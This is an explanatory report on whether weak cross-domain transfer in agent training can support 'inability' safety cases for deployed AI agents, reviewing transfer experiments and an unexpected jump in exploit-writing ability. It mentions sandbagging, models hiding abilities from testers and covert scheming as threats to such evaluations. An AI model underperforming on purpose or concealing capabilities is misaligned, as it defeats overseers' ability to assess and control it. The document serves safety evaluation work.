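# Weak Cross-Domain Transfer as Evidence in Safety Cases for Deployed AI Agents

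## Safety cases, inability claims and the argument from weak transfer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms have written them for decades, and AI developers and governments have more recently adopted the idea for the most capable AI models. The simplest of several ways to argue such a case for an AI system is an inability claim, which is the claim that the system lacks the ability to cause a given harm, regardless of its goals or its users' intentions.

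Evidence for an inability claim usually comes from giving the system dangerous tasks, or safe stand-ins for them, and watching it fail. Another possible source is what researchers know about how AI agents learn. (An agent is an AI model that acts step by step with tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers.) Training an agent on one kind of task often improves it a great deal on that kind and only a little on others, which is called weak cross-domain transfer. Weak transfer alone does not establish that an agent trained only on harmless office work can do nothing dangerous outside the office, because that conclusion also depends on many other factors.

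### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), published on the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance site, ASEMS, requires a safety case to argue that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". This qualification matters because nobody can show that a chemical plant or a language model is safe in general. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Their example objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

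Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can judge true or false. "Unit testing is complete" and "this agent cannot break into a network" are both claims. Evidence can be test results, records of past use, analysis or expert judgement, and the argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim. Adelard's notation sets these elements out as a diagram, as does the more widely used Goal Structuring Notation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, presents the reasoning through the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of inductive argument, in which evidence supports a claim without guaranteeing it. Reviewers of a safety case therefore look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that undermine a step in the argument if they hold.

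Safety cases grew out of accidents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries still relied mostly on design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a run of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to object that firms could follow these rules without assessing the safety of the whole system. On 6 July 1988, a disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the British North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, offshore operators had to submit a safety case for each installation, and after 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its case (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

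Safety cases are newer and looser in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that AI safety cases tend to argue from tests on the finished model, whereas safety engineers build their case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

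### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as an infant who cannot yet walk could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it.
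- A control argument holds that the system cannot get past the restrictions around it, though it might do harm without them, like a robber in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but reliably will not, like a robber with a firm commitment to the law.
- A deference argument holds that credible AI advisers judge the system safe, so that people rely on their word as the diamond's owner might rely on a security firm.

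Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in the order given as systems grow more powerful. Later work keeps most of the scheme. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports agreement in the field on a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, with alignment roughly replacing trustworthiness.

An inability argument has a major advantage over a trustworthiness argument because it does not depend on anyone's motives. If an agent cannot break into a network, it does not matter whether the agent is well-meaning or its user is a criminal. But inability is hard to establish. One successful break-in during testing proves the ability, while a failed attempt may mean only that the testers gave the agent the wrong instructions or tools, or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

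Developers sometimes make inability arguments without stating them. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that the argument is implicit whenever somebody uses tests of dangerous abilities to show that a system is safe. The paper spells the argument out so that people can see where they disagree.

### An office agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent that reconciles spreadsheets and fills in web forms. The developer started with a general language model, already trained on an enormous amount of text, and fine-tuned it, meaning it trained the model further on a much smaller set of tasks, all involving spreadsheets and forms. Somebody now claims that the agent could not attack a computer network.

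A deployed agent is a model together with the tools, instructions, memory and permissions it has in real use. Much of this sits in the scaffold, the software that lets the model act in a loop. A model with a browser and a guest account is a different deployed agent from the same model with a command line and an administrator's password. Published safety cases can be vague about which parts of the agent they cover. In its "scheming inability" case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the skills to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

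A domain is a family of tasks that share knowledge, inputs and possible actions. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same three features to describe how training environments differ. By this definition, spreadsheet work and network intrusion are different domains because they require different background knowledge and most of what the agent sees and does is different. The two domains overlap, though. One of the oldest ways to break into a website is to type a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the office agent routinely types into forms.

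Cross-domain transfer is the change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. Write A for office work and B for intrusion:

transfer from A to B = score in B after training in A − score in B before training in A

Transfer is the difference between a model's score before training, called the starting level, and its score afterwards. If a model scored 4 out of 100 on a test of intrusion before its office training and 6 afterwards, the transfer was 2 points, the same as if it had gone from 60 to 62. Transfer alone therefore doesn't limit how high either score could be.

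The remaining distinction is between ability, what a model can do, and disposition, what it tends to do. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to break into a colleague's account, and it refuses. The employee then asks it to "restore access" to the same account, and it gets in. The agent was able to break in all along, and its refusal reflected only its disposition. Anthropic made both kinds of claim in one sentence of a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. The company was "moderately confident" both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, a claim about disposition, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, a claim about ability. Other writers don't separate the two as clearly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified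 or used" and the claim that training makes it refuse dangerous requests as examples of a single type of argument. The two don't belong together, because someone who can modify a model can often train the refusals away, and then only the claim about ability is useful.

### The argument in seven premises

The argument from weak transfer needs seven premises when written out in full, although it sounds like a single step from narrow training to narrow ability. The list is this report's own reconstruction, and published safety cases use only parts of it.

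1. Distance: the dangerous domain lies outside the agent's training.
2. Weak transfer: the gains from training carry over little to the outside domains that researchers have tested.
3. Low starting level: the model was already unable to do the dangerous task before this training.
4. Representativeness: the dangerous domain behaves like the outside domains tested.
5. Full measurement: the tests show the best that the agent can do in deployment.
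6. Stability: no cheap later change reveals or adds the ability.
7. Necessity: serious harm requires that ability.

It follows from these premises that the deployed agent cannot cause serious harm outside its training domains. For the office agent, "the dangerous domain" is network intrusion. To reach the general conclusion, a developer would have to repeat the exercise for every other domain in which an agent could cause serious harm.

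Several of the premises have counterparts in published work. DeepMind uses a version of Necessity in its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and great stealth to do severe harm. The standard inability argument in Clymer and colleagues requires that fine-tuning reliably bring out what the model can do, which corresponds to Full measurement, and that the model stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it, which corresponds to Stability. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models had limited agentic abilities and then asked whether sandbagging could have distorted that assessment. The present argument is distinguished by Weak transfer and Representativeness, which together let measurements in harmless domains substitute for a test of the finished agent in the dangerous one.

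A rough sum shows how the premises fit together:

best performance in deployment = starting level + transfer + elicitation gap + later gains

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is the difference between its test score and that best performance. As an invented example, suppose an intrusion test is scored out of 100 and serious harm requires a score of 50. If an agent starts at 5 and we add 3 points for transfer, 4 for the elicitation gap and 3 for later gains, it reaches 15, so the inability claim appears to hold by a wide margin. Real abilities do not add up so neatly (a better scaffold may help a better model more), but the sum makes it easy to see what happens when a premise is missing.

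The second term measures transfer only if Distance holds. If the training tasks included a few hundred in which the agent reset passwords and ran scripts on a company server, then whatever it gained at intrusion came from practice, which can add tens of points. Distance can also be true of the fine-tuning but false of the underlying model. Intrusion lies outside the office tasks, but the model has very probably read a great deal about network security. Developers also can't judge distance by how similar the tasks look. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), by researchers at Meta, found that realism and similarity of text were not the main predictors of transfer between agent tasks. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, helped agents in a simulated science laboratory more than training in a realistic household did.

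Without Weak transfer, the office training might have given the agent the ability. Training an agent to reconcile a hundred spreadsheets rewards it for following a long plan, noticing when a step has failed and trying another approach. An intruder has to do these things too.

Low starting level is the easiest premise to overlook, because studies of transfer focus on changes. An agent that gains 3 points on top of 60 ends at 63, well past the level at which it becomes dangerous. In a harmless example from Xi and colleagues, a model was already good at BabyAI, a simple grid world, scoring 67 out of 100 before they had trained it on anything. Training it on household chores produced a small gain, to 73.

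Without Representativeness, the measurements are not evidence about the domain of concern. Researchers measure transfer between domains that are convenient to test, such as shopping, search and games. Even if average transfer across these is small, transfer to network intrusion could be large. There is some reason to suspect that it is, because intrusion largely involves reading and writing code. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that transfer is strong in mathematics, code and science, which models encounter often in their original training, and minimal in sparsely covered areas such as abstract logic.

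Full measurement fails if the agent can do more in deployment than it did in the test. The testers might give the office agent twenty steps and a browser, while the customer gives it a whole night and a command line. Clymer and colleagues note that careful prompting alone can greatly improve a model's performance, and that more advanced systems might hide what they can do. In the calculation above, a gap of 40 instead of the 4 the developer assumed is enough to overturn the result.

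Stability concerns whether the claim remains true in the months after the test. It can become false if a customer connects a new tool or fine-tunes the agent on the company's own server logs, or if somebody publishes a better scaffold. In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues include an explicit buffer for a year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting and for a certain amount of further training. Once events use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that some of the abilities whose absence makes a model safe also make a product useful, so the developer is working to add them.

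If Necessity fails, people can come to harm even if everything else in the argument holds. For example, the office agent might be unable to break into anything but have the finance department's permission to change suppliers' bank details. It could then misread a column and send a hospital's drug budget to strangers. The inability claim about intrusion would still be true, but it would be irrelevant to the accident. DeepMind's reviewers raised a similar objection to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing ordinary software failures in which nobody was hiding anything.

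If a premise is missing, the developer cannot infer from this argument that the office agent is harmless, though the agent may still be harmless even if every test of it was bad. Under a burden of proof that treats systems as unsafe until shown otherwise, the agent must then be treated as unsafe unless other evidence makes up for the missing premise.

The same holds in weaker form for premises that are only doubtful. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the seven. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven premises hold is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment. If the total doubt had to stay within that figure and were divided equally, each premise could have only about a 0.014%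 chance of being false. That standard is too strict, since a false premise is far from certain to cause a catastrophe, but it suggests that the argument will seldom be enough to justify a high-stakes decision on its own.

### Why somebody would make this argument

The people most likely to defend the argument are those who would otherwise have to pay for proper tests of each dangerous ability. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) first works out how the system might cause harm. Because nobody can let a model try to build a biological weapon, the team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that a model would have to master before it could do the real thing. Humans demonstrate these tasks, and the model is fine-tuned on the demonstrations to draw out hidden ability. The developer must also check that the fine-tuning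 worked, and must repeat the whole procedure for each dangerous domain.

Suppose that developers build three hundred specialised agents from one general model, for tasks such as payroll, customs forms and dental appointments. A defender could argue that repeating the full set of tests for each agent would be absurd and would take scarce red-teamers away from models that warrant their attention. The defender would instead test the underlying model once, thoroughly, to establish that its dangerous abilities start at a low level, and then argue that a few weeks of training on dental appointments did not teach it to hack. Weak transfer would then be a reason to keep relying on the original test results after specialised training, rather than a substitute for testing. This seems to be the best version of the argument, and it is much more modest than the claim that narrow training proves narrow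 ability.

The defender also has some reason to expect that an agent trained on spreadsheets will gain little skill at other tasks, because many trained skills are narrow. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on household tasks, its score on those tasks rose by 65 points, while its average score in four other environments rose by 3. In two of their ten such comparisons, the average score in the other environments fell.

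A subtler advantage of the argument from weak transfer is that it uses evidence about how an agent was made, in the form of a record of what its training contained and what that training changed. Feakins and colleagues complained that AI developers test the finished product and ignore how it was made. In this respect, the argument is closer to ordinary safety engineering than a bare list of failed hacking attempts would be.

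The strength of the argument from weak transfer depends mostly on how far the underlying model's ability falls below the dangerous level. The same is true of the AI Security Institute's inability template, which the Institute considers a good argument for systems of low enough ability but says should inspire less confidence as test results approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous. If the underlying model can barely complete the easiest intrusion exercises, the office agent would not threaten the network even if transfer were several times what anybody has measured and the tests missed a fair amount of its ability. If the model already completes most of the exercises, small errors in any of the premises are enough to make the safety claim false, however little the model learned about intrusion from training on spreadsheets.

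## How far training in one domain improves agents in others

Researchers can test Weak transfer and Low starting level in a single experiment, because measuring a gain requires measuring the starting level. They first test a model in several environments, which are simulated settings with their own tasks, such as an online shop, where the agent acts and a program scores the result. They then train the model in one environment and test it again in all of them. The change in the training environment's score shows whether the training worked, and the changes in the other scores are the transfer.

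The training is nearly always reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from the task, so an agent usually needs a little ability in a domain before practice there can improve it.

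### Gains in the training environment and elsewhere

Xi and colleagues ran this experiment with five environments. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that matches a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores by typing commands, and in BabyAI it walks around a grid world and moves objects. The environments differ in what the agent has to know, what it sees and what it may do. For example, BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, whereas ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

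They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They trained each model separately in each of five environments, producing ten agents. They then tested every agent in all five environments and averaged its scores over eight attempts at each task. In the environment where an agent had trained, its score rose by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In the other four environments, the average rise was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model. The 7B model's average gain in the other environments was therefore about a twelfth of its gain in the training environment, and this average supports Weak transfer well.

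The scores of the 7B model, from Xi and colleagues, were as follows:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting level) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
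| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Transfer was much stronger between tasks of different difficulty in the same environment. Xi and colleagues sorted each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the 7B model solved them before training, then trained the model on only the easy ones. Its score on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on the hard tasks themselves. Training on easy tasks also raised the score on hard tasks from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld, but only from 10.4 to 21.1 in SearchQA.

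This matters for where a developer draws the boundary of a domain. If the training included even easy tasks from the dangerous domain, Distance fails for the hard tasks too, and the small averages for transfer between environments do not apply.

### The model trained on SearchQA

The 7B model trained on SearchQA gained 14.9 points there and an average of 5.9 in the other four environments, which fits the general pattern. But the four individual changes were +18.5 in WebShop, +13.3 in BabyAI, +1.6 in TextCraft and −9.8 in ALFWorld, so the model improved more at shopping than at the question answering it was trained on.

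Xi and colleagues compared transcripts to find out why. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the shop's search box and struggled to pick the right product from the results. After practising with a search engine, it searched for the key details and extracted what it needed. Shopping and answering trivia questions both involve a search box, even though they look like different domains.

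For safety, the largest transfer matters more than the average. A claim that an agent cannot cause serious harm outside its training domains covers every such domain, so a large gain in one of them can be enough to refute it. An agent that gets better at breaking into networks is no safer for getting worse at household chores. The table contains twenty pairs of different training and test environments, with changes ranging from −18.3 to +18.5. The largest gain is more than five times the average, and a few more environments might well have produced a larger one.

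The final level matters as well as the gain. In BabyAI, the model ended at 80.3, not far below the 88.8 that it reached by training there, mostly because it had started at 67.0. The relation is simply:

level after training = starting level + transferred gain

Weak transfer limits only the gain, whereas an inability claim is about the level, so the developer needs:

starting level + largest plausible gain < dangerous level

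In the invented intrusion test used earlier, serious harm required 50 points. An agent that starts at 5 would reach 8.4 with the average transfer of the 7B model and 23.5 with the largest, so the inability claim survives either way. An agent that starts at 35 would reach 38.4 with the average transfer and 53.5 with the largest. A developer who looked only at the average would wrongly pass it. (Points on different tests are not really interchangeable, and WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit while the other three environments do not, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.)

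Transfer is also harder to predict when an agent trains in several domains, as commercial agents usually do. The 7B model scored 28.6 in WebShop before training, 34.3 after training in ALFWorld, and 47.1 after training in SearchQA. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised its score to 53.0, a gain roughly equal to the sum of the two separate gains. In the reverse order, it reached only 39.4, lower than after SearchQA alone. A developer therefore can't calculate the effect of combined training from the effects of training in each domain, and has to test the finished agent.

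### What makes transfer stronger or weaker

Transfer depends at least as much on the environment where an agent is tested as on the one where it was trained. Training in other environments always raised the 7B model's BabyAI score, by 5.9 to 13.3 points, but never moved its SearchQA score by much more than 2 points in either direction. Xi and colleagues suggest that transfer to BabyAI and TextCraft is easy because they require little background knowledge, and that transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA is difficult because they have strict rules about valid actions and give little feedback. These features can't fully explain the difference, because TextCraft and ALFWorld have identical entries in Xi and colleagues' own list of features, yet training elsewhere always helped the 7B model in TextCraft and hurt it in ALFWorld half the time.

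Better software might also prevent some of the failures in unfamiliar environments. In WebShop, forgetting or contradicting their own earlier steps accounted for 4% of errors among agents trained there and 22% among agents trained elsewhere. A scaffold that kept good notes might recover part of the lost performance without further training.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, the Meta researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of similar size, and their results seem to support weak transfer even more strongly. Of 18 scores in environments where the agent had not trained, 16 were below the starting level. Sokoban was better preparation for the science laboratory than household chores only in that it lowered the laboratory score less, from 18 to 13, compared with a drop to 10 after the chores.

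The researchers looked for features of the training environments that went with smaller performance losses in other environments, and settled on two. One was the amount of information the agent had to take in at each step, measured in characters (about 3,100 in Sokoban and 1,600 in ALFWorld). The other was the length of the plan the task required, measured by the average number of steps, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50. Sokoban and the laboratory required the longest plans, and training in them reduced performance elsewhere the least. Four environments are too few to establish much of a correlation, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

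They then tested the idea about information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as a remark that the wall was painted blue, to what the agent saw in about half of its training attempts. The tasks stayed the same. Agents trained in ALFWorld with the extra details scored 23.8 in WebShop, compared with 15.2 for those trained without them. For agents trained on Sokoban, the scores were 24.8 and 15.0. A few other scores fell by 2 or 3 points, but most rose.

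If irrelevant remarks about the wall can change transfer by 9 points, transfer depends on the training recipe as well as the pair of domains. A transfer figure in a safety case would therefore apply only to the recipe it was measured on, which is a problem because developers have good commercial reasons to keep changing their recipes to increase transfer.

**Step-by-step reasoning.** The same researchers trained agents with and without written reasoning before each action. After training on household chores in ALFWorld, an agent that reasoned scored 30.5 in the shopping environment WebShop, and one that did not scored 1.0. In another set of runs, with an earlier version of the model, the agent without reasoning scored slightly higher in ALFWorld (77 against 73) but much lower in WebShop (0.8 against 15.2), so the ALFWorld scores did not reveal the difference in transfer.

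However, they switched reasoning off during testing as well as training, so part of the collapse may be the loss any model would suffer from acting without reasoning. There was also an exception, as agents trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without reasoning. Still, a developer who measured transfer on an agent without reasoning and then deployed one with it could misjudge transfer by a wide margin.

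Experiments support the earlier point that training in other domains helps more with subjects that are common in a model's original training, called pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six domains in turn. Scores in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining, rose readily even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output improved mainly when the model trained on problems of the same kind.

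Cheng and colleagues propose that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning on almost any subject could draw this knowledge out. The experiment tested single questions rather than agents. If the hypothesis is right, it strengthens the suspicion that network intrusion is among the subjects that improve easily with training on others.

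A defender of the argument from weak transfer can reasonably reply that serious intrusion is hard. Cheng and colleagues found that, even within mathematics and code, training on other domains improved scores on difficult tests, such as competition problems, much less than on easy ones. Scores on the tasks with the lowest starting scores improved almost not at all. But difficulty here is relative to the model, so the reply helps a developer whose model is bad at intrusion and is of little use to one whose model is already fairly good at it.

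*Playing with Fire* reports a similar dependence on prior ability in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The experiment used three scaffolds that gave the model different amounts of information about the state of the game and left it to work out the rest. A 4-billion-parameter model made large gains on the scaffolds it trained with, but these did not transfer to an unfamiliar scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. A 120-billion-parameter model, which played Hanabi better before training, transferred its gains to every unfamiliar scaffold.

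The models in this comparison differed in both size and prior ability, so it can't separate the effects of the two, and switching scaffolds within one game is a much smaller change than switching from spreadsheets to intrusion. But the Llama experiments point the same way. Llama-3.1-8B could do almost nothing in the science laboratory, and its performance stayed near zero even with extensive reinforcement learning until the researchers trained it on expert demonstrations.

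The premises Low starting level and Weak transfer therefore seem to be either both true or both false. A model that is very weak in a domain tends to gain little there from training elsewhere, while a competent one starts higher and may also gain more. This makes the argument from weak transfer stronger for weak models, and weaker for strong ones, than it would be if the two premises were unrelated.

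The Hanabi experiments also suggest that how similar two tasks look does not reliably predict transfer. Training the smaller model to work out hidden cards did not give it a skill that carried over directly to other Hanabi scaffolds. Yet its chance of solving hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi within eight tries rose from 15% to 37%, and then to 61% after further training on Hanabi.

### Studies that find wider transfer

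The study closest to the office agent comes from Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks for AI models. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, browsers and command lines. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. On unseen office tasks of the same kind, the model's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. None of the training tasks was software engineering, but the model also improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. Its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line jobs, and it improved on three tests of general tool use.

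The researchers compared transcripts from before and after training and concluded that the model had learned better working habits. One was checking its work, which is useful in any domain, including intrusion. In one office task, the untrained model produced a partial list of 44 books, reread the list and declared the library catalogue complete. The trained model checked two views of the workbook against each other before continuing. In software tasks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

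There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once and report no margins of error. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on 3,000 successful transcripts from another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement in coding may have come from imitating that model's habits. Low-scoring attempts also earned some reward just for using tools and finishing normally, so the model may have learned partly to try harder. Terminal-Bench was also not entirely new to the model, because the training included command lines.

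The average gain on the five outside tests in the office study was 5.4 points, which is not very different in absolute terms from the 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues' 7B model gained in the five environments. The studies differ more clearly in how consistent the outside gains were and how large they were relative to gains in the training domain. All five outside scores rose in the office study, whereas a quarter of the 7B model's fell. The average outside gain was nearly a third of the gain on office tasks, compared with a twelfth for the 7B model. Whether 5 points counts as weak depends on the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model solved about 42 more of the 731 software problems after training on office work.

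In a later experiment at the same company, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). The model improved on all six outside tests. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which includes some security tasks, rose from 67.4% to 82.0% with a scaffold it had not used in training. It completed five of 20 very large software projects, up from one before training. Both the training and the tests were programming work, so the results are weaker evidence against weak cross-domain transfer than the size of the gains suggests.

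The study by Mehta and colleagues is more informative about low starting levels. On one of the tests, they examined the 83 attempts that the model had failed before training. Half of them had passed at least 86% of the checks on the new feature, and the typical failure was nearly finished, with only one or two requirements missing. Because the test counted all of these as failures, slightly more careful work could turn many of them into successes at once. The same could happen with intrusion, where an agent that completes six of seven steps may score zero, the same as one that fails at the first. A developer who relies on a low starting level should check how far the failed attempts got.

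A model's starting level also depends on whether it is tested with a tool. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models on mathematics problems alone to use a code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs. On three tests of broader reasoning, including science questions, the trained model with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.2%. An ordinary model of the same size averaged 44.7% without the tool and 38.7% with it, apparently because it had not learned to use the tool well. The gain is 8.5 points or 14.5, depending on which score counts as the starting level. At 32 billion parameters, it is 10.2 points or 15.4. The higher score is the sensible starting level for a safety case, because it is closer to what the model could already do.

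Training in one domain may also help an agent learn faster on the job in another. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a grid game with scrambled controls. The agent played several rounds with the same controls and wrote itself notes between rounds. Training raised its success rate from 18% to 45% in the first round, and from 28% to 76% in the fourth, when it had notes to use. The model also improved at an alchemy game and in a simulated computer terminal, although it had trained in neither. In the terminal, however, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so Chen and colleagues are unsure what had carried over. If the ability to learn from notes does transfer, an agent's performance in an unfamiliar domain will depend on how long it has been working there, and a test of its first attempt will underestimate the level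 it can reach.

### From small models to frontier models

The best evidence for weak transfer in agents comes from open models released in 2024 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The most capable models today are far larger and have had much more training.

Results from small models are mixed on whether size affects transfer. Xi and colleagues measured almost the same average transfer for their 3B and 7B models, and Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Results for individual pairs of environments varied much more with size. After training in BabyAI, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while the 7B model's fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the 7B model's score fell because it had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions, but the same model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which provide no such lists.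 An inability claim about intrusion needs a transfer figure for a particular pair of domains. If the effect of identical training can reverse between two sizes of one model, a developer has little basis for applying a small model's figure for such a pair to a model a hundred times as large.

Larger models could plausibly transfer less. Part of what a small model learns in WebShop or ALFWorld is the basic skill of being an agent, which includes issuing valid commands and keeping track of what it has just done. A frontier model already has these skills, so a few weeks of training on spreadsheet work would add less to its general ability. Larger models could also transfer more, because they have more knowledge of every domain and the Hanabi experiments suggest that gains carry over better to models with prior ability. The results at 120 billion parameters and above lean towards more transfer,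 but those experiments also used different tasks and training methods, and two of them come from a company that benefits commercially when training generalises. None of them repeats the five-environment design at a larger scale, so the effect of size remains unclear.

The uncertainty may not matter much for a payroll agent built from a 3-billion-parameter model, since a direct test would probably show that the agent starts far below the dangerous level of intrusion skill. It matters more for an office agent built on a frontier model, because such models are already considerably skilled at attacking networks.

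## Dangerous abilities that appeared without training for them

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-known case of an AI model gaining a dangerous ability that its developer says it did not set out to teach. The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. Anthropic's own security testers wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

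This case tests Distance and Representativeness together. If hacking was outside the model's training, then its other training improved its hacking far more than the experiments with online shops and grid worlds would suggest, which counts against Representativeness. If hacking is so close to programming that it was not really outside the training, then Distance was false.

### Exploit tests before and after Mythos Preview

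In one comparison, Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in another 29 cases. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so the exploits were not working attacks on the full browser.

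Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program at tier 5. Opus 4.6, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

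These were a company's tests of its own product. The following month, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from tests designed largely by university researchers. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and leaves the engine's sandbox on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 21 of them. No other model did so with the standard scaffold, though one did so twice with a proprietary scaffold.

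In March, a month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In its internal tests, the model's success rate at writing exploits unaided was near 0%. A developer could honestly have cited that figure in a safety case. The figure was still true of Opus 4.6 in April, but it did not predict how well an agent built on Anthropic's next model could write exploits.

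### Simulated networks from April to December 2026

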